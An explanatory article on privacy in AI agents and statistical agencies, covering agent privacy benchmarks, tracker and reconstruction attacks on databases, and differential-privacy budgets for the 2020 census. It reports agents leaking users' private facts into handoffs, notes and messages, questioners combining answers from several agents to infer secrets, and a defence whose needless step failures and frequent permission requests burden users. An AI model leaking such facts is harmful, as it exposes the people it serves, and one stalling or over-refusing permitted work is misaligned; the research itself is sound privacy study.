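*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) tested nine agents on office work without a hostile questioner or a full set of privacy rules. Each of the 2,150 cases requires several software tools. For a clinic visit, the agent registers the patient, records the visit, takes payment, sends a notification and hands the case to another team. The researchers made a table of the facts each tool needs. The patient's symptom, for example, belongs in the registration but not in the payment. The researchers did not show the agent this table, and afterwards compared it with logs of what each tool had received.

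They wrote 1,150 of the cases themselves. On these, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for task success, but made between 17 and 29 percent of the forbidden disclosures they had a chance to make. Kimi K2.5 had one of the highest task success scores and one of the worst leak rates, at 28 percent.

Most of the leaks happened when agents passed work along. Across the agents, the leak rate was 51 percent for support tickets and 35 percent for handoffs to other teams. In one clinic case, GPT-5.5 completed every step but copied the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and the last digits of their payment card into the handoff. The next team needed only the case status and the next step. More than 80 percent of the message, description and work-note boxes that agents filled in contained at least one forbidden fact. Restricting the other fields on a form therefore does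 little to prevent leaks if the agent can put the same facts in a notes box.

In October 2026, Staab and colleagues followed their small trial with a much larger test called PrivacyBench, which has 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. In each sequence, an agent works through errands using someone's email, calendar and notes, while new messages arrive. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it. The agent has to infer from the context who should know what, because nothing carries a label such as "confidential". Every task can be completed without a leak, and AI judges check whether the agent completed it and whether it leaked anything.

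Six agents with no special protection had average utility scores of 0.85 to 0.97 out of 1. They leaked nothing on 68 to 90 percent of the steps, but completed only 13 to 53 percent of the sequences without a leak. At least 85 percent of each agent's leaks happened on steps where it also did what the user wanted.

Staab and colleagues then tried two defences. One was a simple instruction to preserve the user's privacy. The other, PrivacyFlow, makes the model list, before it acts, who would receive each piece of information and what they could infer from it.

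| Model | Defence | Sequences without a leak | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 51.6% | 0.846 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Instruction | 50.0% | 0.759 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PrivacyFlow | 81.7% | 0.759 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None | 52.9% | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Instruction | 46.5% | 0.969 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | PrivacyFlow | 75.1% | 0.942 |
| Kimi K2 | None | 13.0% | 0.892 |
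| Kimi K2 | Instruction | 16.5% | 0.838 |
| Kimi K2 | PrivacyFlow | 58.8% | 0.780 |

For Claude and Gemini, the simple instruction made both privacy and utility slightly or considerably worse, so having no defence dominates it. Privacy instructions worked better in the test by Tamber and colleagues, so their effect may depend on the wording or the task. PrivacyFlow greatly improved privacy but reduced utility for every model.

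Much of that lost utility did not improve privacy. PrivacyFlow caused Gemini 3.8 Flash to fail 240 steps that it had completed without the defence. On 201 of them, the judges found no leak in either version. Usually the agent acted but left out necessary details or got them wrong. Better planning could recover some of this utility without reducing privacy.

### Why the same model can look safe and unsafe

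GLM-5.1 had the best average score in POLAR-Bench, where it hid 99.2 percent of the protected facts, but it had the worst leak rate of the nine agents in ToolPrivacyBench, at 29 percent. GPT-5.4 hid 99.9 percent in POLAR-Bench but leaked something on 17 percent of the steps in PrivacyBench. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things.

| | POLAR-Bench | ToolPrivacyBench | PrivacyBench |
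|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy rules | In a written policy | Hidden from the agent | Hidden from the agent |
| Recipient | An AI model seeking private facts | Business software and other teams | People and companies in the user's life |
| Task | Answer questions about a document | Complete a process with several tools | Do four to eight errands in sequence |
| What counts as a failure | Each protected fact revealed | Each fact sent to a tool that doesn't need it | Each step, or whole sequence, with a leak |
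| How the test finds leaks | Text matching | Matching that includes paraphrases | AI judge |

The written policy is probably the most important difference. In POLAR-Bench, the average privacy score varied by less than four points between the five kinds of policy, so the kind mattered little once someone had written the policy down. In the other two tests, the agent first had to realise that a fact should be kept from a particular recipient. The agent also has a reason to be careful when a stranger asks for a bank account number, but not when it sees an empty box for notes.

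Differences in scoring widen the gap. PrivacyBench counts a whole sequence as a failure after one leak, while in POLAR-Bench a model that reveals one of six protected facts still scores 83 percent for that case. POLAR-Bench's text matching also misses leaks that are worded differently. Before the test, the same kind of software rejected a document because it contained "requiring manual review" instead of "requires manual review". An agent that paraphrases a diagnosis could therefore escape detection, so POLAR-Bench may overstate privacy. It may also understate utility, because it misses needed facts that the agent paraphrases.

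These results cannot show how much each difference contributes. A developer could measure how much the written rules matter by running the ToolPrivacyBench cases twice, once with the researchers' table in the agent's instructions and once without it. Until then, POLAR-Bench is the better guide for products whose users or operators spell out what to protect, and the other two tests are better for products that rely on the agent's judgement.

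### How a chart can mislead

A model's worst result may matter more than its average, because an attacker, such as a landlord who wants to know a tenant's budget, will use whichever approach works. In POLAR-Bench, Apertus-70B kept 58 percent of protected facts hidden across all kinds of questioning, but only 30 percent when the questioner used yes-or-no questions. Each answer gives away little, but several together can reveal the fact.

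Counting every leak equally can hide the most harmful ones. In ToolPrivacyBench, agents disclosed forbidden security details, such as access keys, at 41 percent of opportunities, compared with 24 percent for names and other direct identifiers. Weighting leaks by severity can also change whether one model dominates another, meaning that it is both more useful and less risky. On the cases that Hu and colleagues wrote, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on task success (96.8 against 95.9) and leaked slightly less (18.4 percent against 18.5). When the researchers gave sensitive facts more weight, GPT-5.5's leak rate rose to 19.4 percent and Claude's barely changed, so neither model dominated. These gaps are too small to show that one model is safer.

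*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) showed that utility averages cause the same problem. The researchers studied what happens when a program removes private details from a user's request before sending it to a remote AI model. They took 384 requests with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time and had another model score the answers.

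When the user wanted a specific task done, removing details about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points, but removing health details barely changed it (a rise of 0.19). Replacing the health details with invented ones scored 14 points worse than removing them, because the model relied on the false information. When the user wanted a personal conversation, inventing health details worked slightly better than removing them. A chart that averaged the two kinds of request would not show which method to use for either kind. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers divided the requests among 42 combinations of purpose and type of information.

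Liu and colleagues also built a program that runs on the user's device and has two modes, one favouring privacy and the other utility. The modes are two points on the same chart, like two levels of noise. In a test on 200 requests, the privacy mode left 40.5 percent of the sensitive statements in place. In the utility mode, 86.8 percent of the answers were at least as good as the answers to the original requests. When an answer returns from the remote model, the program puts the private details back in. In an earlier version, this step raised the share of equally good or better answers from 62 to 65.5 percent without revealing anything more to the remote model, so the version with the step dominates the one without it.

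A chart that is accurate for its test can also mislead about everyday use. PrivacyBench deliberately places sensitive facts next to needed ones, and inside messages that the agent has to forward. When Hu and colleagues adapted 1,000 cases from other tests, they kept only those with at least 20 opportunities for a forbidden disclosure. They also settled doubtful cases in favour of withholding, so a handoff that names the patient may count as a leak even if a real clinic would want the name. As with the test by Tamber and colleagues, the resulting leak rates are poor predictors of how often agents would leak information in ordinary work.

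Combining the two axes into one score hides the trade-off the chart is meant to show. In POLAR-Bench, GLM-4.7-Flash and Gemma-4-E2B have almost the same average of privacy and utility, but the first leaked about 1 percent of protected facts and the second 28 percent. The average weights privacy and utility equally, so a model that said nothing would score 50, only 12 points below SmolLM3-3B. Hu and colleagues avoid rewarding silence by multiplying task success by a privacy score, which gives an agent that does nothing a zero. Their formula still sets a fixed trade-off between privacy and utility, and they recommend using it only alongside the separate scores.

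Some burdens on the user, such as interruptions, appear on neither axis. PrivacyFlow can ask the user for permission when it is unsure. When Staab and colleagues counted approved requests as safe, GPT-5.4 completed 98 percent of sequences without a leak and with a utility of at least 0.5, up from 70 percent. But it asked for permission on 89 percent of the steps, and the simulated user nearly always said yes. A real user might stop reading the requests or stop using the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 25 percent of the steps and reached 80 percent, up from 68. A third axis for the number of interruptions would show how often each agent interrupted its user to achieve the extra privacy.

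## Counting disclosure over many answers, and what a refusal reveals

Suppose a row in a published table has a total of 20, and its three cells read 7, hidden and 9. Anyone can work out that the hidden value is 4. No single published number reveals it, but together they do, so the agency has to hide a second cell in the row. This is called complementary (or secondary) suppression, and it is why Birch's brewery figure was withheld.

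Hiding one more cell may not be enough, because most tables also have column totals. Here is the same row in a small table before any suppression:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 19 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 15 | 39 |

If the agency hides only the 4 and the 7, a reader can recover the 7 from column A (12 − 5) and then the 4 from row 1, so the agency must also hide the 5 and the 8. The reader then knows only that the secret value lies between 0 and 11, but the agency has hidden three harmless figures to protect one.

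Even this works only if the reader knows nothing else. Someone who learns the 5 from a newspaper can work out the 7, the 4 and the 8. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give this weakness as one reason for adopting differential privacy. A single known value can reveal an arbitrarily large share of the hidden cells. That value may become public years later, for example when another organisation releases overlapping data and hides different cells.

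### Permitted questions that isolate one person

In the 1970s, computer scientists studied databases that answer questions as they arrive, which resemble an assistant more closely than a fixed set of tables does. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that a questioner can almost always get around the obvious safeguard of refusing any question about too few people.

Their example is an imaginary university department with 12 employees. The database refuses questions about fewer than two people or more than ten. The questioner wants the salary of Dodd, the only woman among the computer science professors, and asks two permitted questions:

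- The total salary of all five women is $90,000.
- The total salary of the four women who are not computer science professors is $75,000.

The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

The questioner does not have to design a new group for each target. In this database, "men" works for everyone. The questioner first asks for the men's total ($104,000) and the women's total ($90,000), which add up to $194,000. Next come two padded questions, one about everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), and one about everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). The padded groups count Dodd twice and everyone else once:

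$119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000

Denning and colleagues call such a group a general tracker. If the database refuses questions about fewer than k of its n people, any group of 2k to n − 2k people works. A general tracker can therefore exist unless k is more than a quarter of n. A limit that high makes the database refuse so many questions that it is of little use, and other combinations of questions may still get around it.

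An assistant that answers questions about staff records has the same weakness. A manager could ask how many sick days a team of eight took last year, then ask for the total without Dana. A rule against discussing individuals would allow both questions. Checking each conversation for such pairs would miss them if the manager asked the second question in a new conversation the next day, or had a colleague ask it.

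### Rebuilding a database from approximate answers

Noise stops simple subtraction from giving an exact result. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much noise a database needs if it answers many questions. In their model, each person has one yes-or-no secret, such as whether they have a certain illness. A snoop knows everything else about these people and asks how many members of various groups are ill. Every answer may contain an error.

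*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two main results. In the first, the snoop asks about every possible group, and each answer can be wrong by up to 5 percent of the number of people in the database, or five in a database of 100. The snoop then searches for any list of 100 yes-or-no guesses that fits every answer to within five.

Such a list can be wrong about 20 people at most. Suppose a list marks 11 ill people as "no". One of the snoop's questions was about exactly those 11, and the answer was at least 6. The list implies an answer of 0, which is too far off, so the snoop has already rejected it. A list that fits therefore has at most ten false "no" guesses and, by the same reasoning, at most ten false "yes" guesses.

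If only 20 of the 100 are ill, a snoop who guessed "no" for everyone would do as well, getting 80 right. Asking about every group would also take 2^100 questions, which is too many to ask.

The second result is more practical because the snoop needs only a number of random questions proportional to the number of people, and ordinary optimisation software can find the guesses. But it requires more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of the number of people. For a database of 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100, or 1 percent. The number of wrong guesses grows roughly with the square of the error.

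None of these questions includes anyone's name. Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." Some of these researchers had used reconstruction attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent them with less noise than the theory required. The reconstruction of the 2010 census applied the same idea to published tables.

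### How privacy loss adds up

With differential privacy, an agency can put a limit on the combined effect of many answers. Suppose Bob's record can make one release at most e^ε₁ times as likely and a second release at most e^ε₂ times as likely. For the two together, the limit is:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

So the privacy-loss budgets are added together. The table below uses the earlier example of a snoop who starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that Bob gave a certain answer. Each release is assumed to have an epsilon of 1.

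| Releases | Total epsilon | Highest multiplier | Highest estimate the releases can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | 94% |

An agency that wants to keep the snoop at 23 percent has to fix the total epsilon first and then divide it among its releases. Five equal releases would get an epsilon of 0.2 each, and with the simplest kind of noise, each would need five times as much noise as a single release. For the 2020 census, the Bureau tracked the total in a related unit called rho. Rho also adds up across releases, but the typical error grows only with the square root of their number, so each of five releases would need about 2.2 times as much noise. Abowd and colleagues report that the type of noise suited to rho made the results substantially more accurate.

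The limit still holds if the snoop chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and further analysis of the published figures uses no more of the budget. If another organisation releases data about the same people, and that release also has a budget, the protection weakens by a calculable amount, whereas the protection from hidden cells can fail completely.

The total is an upper limit, so it doesn't show how much a real snoop would learn. *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged the Bureau's theory sound but found its effect on disclosure risk "not well quantified". The group recommended measuring how well a snoop could infer the race of people who differ from the majority on their block. The Bureau's researchers included such a test of the new system in their full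 study of the 2010 census, published the next year.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

A database could instead give exact answers, keep a record of them, and refuse any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal confidential information. But the refusal can also reveal that information.

Suppose Ann received a bonus of $5,000, Ben $3,000 and Cara $8,000. A colleague asks a database for the highest bonus and learns that it is $8,000, then asks for the higher of Ann's and Ben's. The true answer, $5,000, would show that Cara got the $8,000, so the database refuses. If Ann or Ben had received the $8,000, the database could have answered safely, because the colleague would not know which of them got it. A colleague who knows that the database refuses only when an answer would reveal someone's bonus can therefore conclude from the refusal that Cara got $8,000.

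In *Simulatable auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a stricter rule, under which the decision to refuse may depend only on the earlier questions and answers and the new question, all of which the asker already knows. The asker could then predict every refusal, so a refusal would add no information. In the bonus example, the first answer doesn't rule out that Cara has the highest bonus, so the database has to refuse the second question whoever has it. The original rule would have allowed an answer two times out of three, if each of the three people is equally likely to have the highest bonus.

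An AI agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a manager asks the agents of 100 absent employees whether each absence is for health reasons. Twenty of the employees are ill. The table compares three rules the agents could follow, assuming the manager knows which rule they use.

| Rule for refusing | Ill employees refused | Healthy employees refused | Chance that a refusal means illness |
|---|---|---|---|
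| Only when there is an illness | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| When there is an illness, and for a random quarter of the others | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Every question about health | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The first rule exposes every ill employee, though it looks considerate. Under the last rule, a refusal leaves the manager with the same 20 percent estimate as before. But the agents must also refuse to answer about 80 people with nothing to hide, some of whom would have liked their manager to know they were well. If the agents let those people opt out, the employees who still refuse will be mostly ill, and refusing will no longer protect them.

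A rule against discussing a topic has to define the topic by the question rather than the answer. If a manager asks why someone is away, an agent that refuses to discuss health might reply "moving house" for one employee and decline to answer for another. The refusal then reveals the second employee's illness, although the agent followed its rule. A rule against giving any reason for an absence would avoid this.

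Selective refusals can reveal other kinds of information too. A user might list ten ingredients for an explosive and ask about each. If the assistant explains why nine would not work and refuses to discuss the tenth, it has identified the one that would. A shop's AI assistant that discusses every brand except one reveals something about its confidential instructions. To avoid this, the assistant in either case would have to decline the whole set of questions, including those it could have answered safely.

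### How leaks accumulate over an agent's tasks

Most tests of agents report how often one reply leaks. If each exchange has a probability p of leaking something, and the exchanges are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n exchanges is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exchange has a 0.5 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 200 exchanges is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent. An agent that handles ten messages a day would reach 200 exchanges in under three weeks. To keep the chance of any leak over those exchanges below 5 percent, the rate per exchange would have to be about 0.026 percent, or one in 3,900.

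Real leaks are not independent. Suppose the 0.5 percent average comes entirely from one user in ten, whose agent leaks in 5 percent of exchanges. After 200 exchanges each, almost all of those users will have had a leak, and the other 90 percent will have had none. The average rate would be the same for a product that exposes 63 percent of its users.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how leaks accumulate. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 personal facts stored in an assistant's memory, and had models write messages for them to recipients such as a landlord, a loan officer or a doctor. Each person had about 46 tasks. The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. For example, a doctor may need to know a patient's blood pressure, but a financial adviser should not be told it. The researchers then calculated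 the share of facts that a model revealed at least once to someone who should not have them.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, this share was 0.1 percent after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. When the researchers ran every task five times, it reached 25.1 percent, because the model leaked different facts in response to the same prompt. In the test, a message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned the tenant's suspended nursing licence, and a message about employee benefits gave the case number of a divorce.

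These figures also show that the chance of a leak varies by fact and by task. If every fact independently had the same 9.6 percent chance of leaking in each run, five runs would expose about 40 percent of them, not 25 percent. Some facts must therefore leak repeatedly while others stay secret. Over the 40 tasks, by contrast, a steady rate of 0.1 percent per task would expose only about 4 percent of facts, less than half the actual figure, so some tasks must have been much more likely to cause leaks than the first.

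The five runs were alternative drafts of the same message, and a real user would normally send only one, so the 25.1 percent is a better guide to what might happen over many similar errands than in a single set of 40. GPT-5 also helped make the test by labelling which facts were appropriate to share, though the researchers used only labels that stayed the same across three different attitudes to privacy. However, the test missed hints, because it counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full.

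The other models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from 14.8 percent for GPT-4o to 69.1 percent for Qwen-3 32B over five runs. GPT-4o also passed on the fewest necessary facts, 44 percent compared with GPT-5's 57 percent. With more cautious instructions, GPT-5 leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Newer models may do better. As the researchers added more inappropriate facts to GPT-5's memory, violations rose steadily while the share of necessary facts it passed on stayed about the same, which matters for any assistant with a long memory.

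### Clues from several sessions or several agents

Those tests looked for facts already stored whole in the assistant's memory. An agent can also piece a secret together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A third session includes a public directory in which the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. No single session shows that the user is having counselling, but the three together do. If the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent might mention the counselling.

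Yang and colleagues built 288 such cases and tested six memory systems with the same small language model, Qwen3.5-9B. They told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. In 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, depending on the memory system, it stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts. The rate was 22.9 percent when the model could read every past session, and zero when it had no history. The model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks with any memory system, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger assistants.

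The researchers also removed the clues that connected the sessions but left the service, place and date visible. This could change whether the model stated the secret, so a filter that checks each stored fact separately would miss part of the risk. A census official who checked each cell of a table without looking at the totals would also miss part of the risk.

Different agents may also hold the pieces. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a company where one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third handles insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and may be worried about his heart.

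The 119 scenarios tested three ways for the agents to defend themselves. Some questioners were after a secret, and others needed to combine harmless facts for a legitimate purpose. The ranges in the table span the results for different models.

| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step about the question | 31–39% (two of the three models) | 64–76% |
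| Each agent also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| The agents share their history of questions and answers, then vote | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Under the third defence, a single vote against answering blocked a question. This defence stopped nearly as many sensitive questions as the second and let more harmless tasks succeed, probably because the agents no longer had to guess what the questioner had already heard. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the answers, so a real attacker who had to devise one might succeed less often. The shared history also creates another risk, because anyone who gained access to it would find in one place the information that the company had kept apart, without having to question the agents.

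### Why free text has no privacy-loss budget

An agency can calculate an epsilon because it knows exactly how much one person's record can change a count, and can add noise to match. But an assistant that books a clinic visit has to pass on one person's facts accurately. Its message should be completely different for a different patient, which a small epsilon rules out. The protection has to come from sending the facts to the right recipient, and differential privacy doesn't distinguish between recipients.

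It is also unclear what the budget would count. A census record has fixed boundaries, but a user's secret may be spread over months of messages, some of them written by other people. People also do not always agree on what counts as a leak, as Tamber and colleagues found with their annotators.

Formal limits exist for narrower tasks. *Auditing Private Prediction*, by Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, examines four methods that apply differential privacy when a model makes a prediction. In one, several models trained on separate parts of the data vote on a label, and the system adds noise to the votes. This suits choosing between a few labels better than writing a letter to a landlord. A survey of privacy in AI agents, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), also mentions formal limits on how leakage accumulates when agents pass work along a chain. To use such a limit, a developer would still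 need a reliable figure for how much each agent leaks.

### What a lab can count instead

A lab can run long sequences of tasks and report the share of users, and the share of private facts, with at least one leak after 10, 50 and 200 exchanges. Unlike an average per reply, these shares would show whether leaks are concentrated among a few users. The tests need to be large, because a tester would have to see about 11,700 independent exchanges without a leak to be 95 percent confident that the leak rate is below the 0.026 percent in the earlier calculation.

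An agent should also add up leaks separately for each recipient. A manager who hears that an employee will be away on Tuesday morning learns very little. After six such messages in six weeks, the manager may suspect that the employee is having a course of medical treatment, even though each message contained only what the task required. The agent could keep a record of what it has told each recipient and check new messages against it. The record would also be sensitive, and it would miss anything recipients told each other.

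To find out what refusals reveal, a tester can create pairs of invented users who are identical except that one has an illness. The tester asks both users' agents the same question many times and compares the replies. Suppose the agent refuses 90 percent of the time for the ill user and 30 percent of the time for the healthy one. A refusal is then three times as likely if the user is ill. An answer reveals even more, because it is seven times as likely if the user is healthy (70 percent compared with 10 percent).

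Epsilon limits these ratios. Ignoring sampling error, an agent with these rates must have an epsilon of at least about 1.95, since e^1.95 is about 7. Chadha and colleagues explain that such testing gives a lower limit on the privacy loss, whereas a mathematical guarantee gives an upper one. Even if the tester finds no difference between the two users, another question or a more careful reading of the replies could still reveal one.

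## Choosing the setting and giving reasons for it

A risk-utility map narrows the choice to the settings on the frontier, and the agency needs a rule for picking one. It can cap the risk and take the most useful setting under the cap, as in the income example, where the snoop had to be wrong by at least $5,000. It can decide how accurate the data must be for a particular use and take the safest setting that meets that standard. Or it can decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to privacy and take the setting that scores best on the two combined.

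Whoever sets a cap or an accuracy target has to choose a number, and a different number leads to a different setting. A cap or target seems easier to defend because nobody has to say how much privacy is worth.

### Weighing privacy against accuracy in school funding

Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, treat the decision as a problem in economics. Whatever epsilon the agency picks applies to everyone, including people who care only about privacy and people who care only about good data. Their model therefore adds up everybody's preferences:

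Welfare = b × I − k × ε

Here k is the harm to the public from each unit of epsilon, and b is the value of each unit of accuracy. I is accuracy, measured as minus the expected squared error, so perfect data score zero. Raising epsilon improves accuracy, but each further unit improves it less. The best setting is the point where the next small increase in epsilon does as much harm as good:

dI/dε = k / b

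They apply this to Title I, a federal grant programme for disadvantaged pupils. In a simplified version, a school district's grant is its number of eligible children multiplied by a spending figure for its state. Suppose the Census Bureau published a noisy count for each of about 13,000 districts. With the simplest kind of noise, each count has an error variance of 2/ε², so the slope dI/dε is 4 × 13,000 / ε³, or 52,000/ε³.

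Abowd and Schmutte value the harm to privacy at $1,400 per child, roughly what identity theft costs a victim, for 46 million children. They assume the harm from misdirected money grows with the square of the amount, and the average squared spending figure is about 20 million. If privacy and accuracy have equal weight, k/b is 46 million × 1,400 / 20 million, or 3,220. Setting 52,000/ε³ equal to 3,220 gives an epsilon of about 2.5.

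The table compares this result with other ways of choosing the setting. The first three rows come from the paper, and the last applies its formula to an invented accuracy target.

| Basis for the choice | Epsilon | Typical error per district | Error per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 |
| Privacy weighted at 0.15 of accuracy | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 |
| Risk capped at an epsilon of 0.1 | 0.1 | about $63,000 | about $18 |
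| Typical error of at most $1,000 | 6.3 | $1,000 | $0.28 |

The weight is 0.15 because misdirected money affects the whole population, while only schoolchildren lose privacy. The cap is 0.1 because privacy advocates usually recommend values well below 1.

Epsilon is not very sensitive to the weights in this model. Doubling the weight on privacy lowers epsilon by only about a fifth, so people who disagree a good deal about privacy could still accept similar settings.

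The inputs are much weaker than the method. A count of poor pupils is unlikely to lead to identity theft, so $1,400 is a doubtful price. "Equal weights" also compares dollars of privacy harm with squared dollars of misdirected money, so the answer depends on the currency unit. Calculating in cents raises epsilon from 2.5 to 11.7. Abowd and Schmutte offer the case as an illustration and acknowledge that almost no evidence shows how much people value accurate public statistics. An agency that wants to use such a weight has to express it in units people can understand and argue about.

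### The accuracy target for the 2020 census

The Census Bureau started from what users needed. Its *2010 Demonstration Data Products* (2019) states the goal as the lowest epsilon that will support users' legitimate needs. The table shows the epsilon budgets for its test releases and for the redistricting files it published in 2021.

| Release | Persons | Housing | Total epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
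| October 2019 and May 2020 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau's April 2021 notices give 0.5 for housing in all four early releases, but the technical paper by Abowd and colleagues gives 2.0 for the first two, and the 2019 memorandum also gives 2.0 for the October 2019 release.

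The Bureau held the early budgets roughly steady to see how much improving the software would help, and never meant to use them for the real census. In the first two releases, which had the same epsilon, the average error in the population of counties with fewer than 1,000 residents fell from 28.5 percent to 2.7 percent. Since the Bureau achieved this without weakening privacy, an agency has good reason to work on its method before it raises the budget.

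The Census Bureau asked the Department of Justice for examples of electoral plans and voting rights cases to decide how accurate redistricting data needed to be. The Bureau's *Meeting Redistricting Data Requirements* gives the resulting target. In any area with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of its share in the confidential census records at least 95 percent of the time.

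Suppose that 260 of a town's 500 residents, or 52 percent, are Hispanic. Any published share from 47 to 57 percent would meet the target, but at 47 percent the group would no longer appear to be a majority. Abowd and colleagues report that, with the final settings, districts near the 50 percent line changed by only a few people and were as likely to move above it as below, which the target itself did not guarantee.

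States would not draw the new districts until they had the data, so the Bureau tested the system on existing areas of similar size, such as towns and block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks). It used 2010 records because if it had tuned the system on the 2020 answers, the settings could have revealed something about those answers.

The tuning took about five months and, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, more than 600 runs. For each level of geography, from the nation down to the block, staff searched for the smallest budget that met the target when every other level had an unlimited budget. They then combined the levels from the top down, and each time they added one, they raised the budgets of the levels included so far until the data met the target again. The result was an epsilon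 of 10.3 for persons, more than twice the earlier figure.

The April data easily met the target for towns. According to the Census Bureau's *New Disclosure Avoidance System Update Meets or Exceeds Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), 99.52 percent of places and similar areas with 500 to 549 people were within the 5 points. The Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* (2021) compared the April data with the published 2010 tables and found that block groups met the standard only from 550 people upwards, slightly above the intended 500. That comparison includes the effects of the 2010 swapping, so it is not an exact test of the target.

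The Bureau also defended the April setting by comparing the noise with ordinary census mistakes. It put the average uncertainty in a county's 2010 population at 960 people and the average error from the new method at five people.

### Why the budget rose again

The redistricting target accounts for most of the rise from 4.5 to 12.2, but not for the June rise to 19.61. The Census Bureau (2021) attributed the June rise mainly to data users who wanted better figures on race, small towns, tribal areas and housing. The committee of senior officials that approved the final settings refused one request for nearly perfect data on single blocks, because no working system of disclosure control could allow it.

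With the final settings, the redistricting standard held for much smaller areas. Wright and Irimata (2021), in *Empirical Study of Two Aspects of the Topdown Algorithm Output for Redistricting*, found that it held for block groups with at least 450 people and towns with at least 200. It also held for every congressional and state legislative district.

This history shows a weakness in choosing utility first. The Bureau had a numerical target for redistricting but no published ceiling on epsilon, so each additional use it accepted as legitimate was a reason to raise epsilon. A target for one use also doesn't ensure accuracy for the others. The Bureau could have avoided some of this by setting targets for the main demographic uses at the start. It did set targets for uncertainty in a later product covering about 1,500 detailed racial, ethnic and tribal groups. The Census Bureau's *Data Quality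 for Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* (2023) explains that the amount of detail for each group depended on its population and the level of geography.

The Bureau also changed how it divided the budget, which the total epsilon doesn't show. The table gives the budget for data about people, measured in rho, the unit the Bureau used for its accounting. Each figure is the level's share multiplied by the total, then rounded.

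| Level of geography | April 2021 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| State | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| County | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Tract | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Block group | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Block | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.05 | 2.56 |

The total budget more than doubled, but the budget for single blocks fell by about four-fifths. Abowd and colleagues say the change better protected information about where people live, which depends mainly on the block-level budget, while making race statistics more accurate for larger areas. Anyone who looked only at the total epsilon would have concluded that every kind of protection had weakened.

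Ron Jarmin, then the Bureau's acting director, said the settings struck "the best balance" between usable statistics and privacy. In announcing them, the Bureau explained the gains in accuracy in some detail but gave no measure of how much extra harm the larger budget might cause. In a later experiment on 2010 data, Abowd and colleagues raised rho by another 10 percent and found that errors fell by roughly 3 percent. Abowd and Schmutte's model requires this kind of slope. To show that the balance was the best, the Bureau would also have had to say how much privacy people would give up for a 3 percent reduction in error.

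### What an epsilon of 19.61 guarantees

At an epsilon of 19.61, one person's record can make a published result up to about 330 million (e^19.61) times as likely. That limit is too loose to be reassuring on its own, because a snoop who initially saw a one-in-a-million chance that Bob gave a certain answer could, in the worst case, end up 99.7 percent sure that he did.

Steven Ruggles, who had also criticised the Bureau's reconstruction experiment, told reporters that "the inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless", according to News Center Maine. He had earlier complained that the test data were too inaccurate. The two complaints are compatible, because a method with a poor trade-off between privacy and accuracy may have no setting that provides enough of both. However, Kenny and colleagues found the new method about as accurate as swapping, and the Bureau's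 attack on the 2010 tables had shown how little swapping protected some people.

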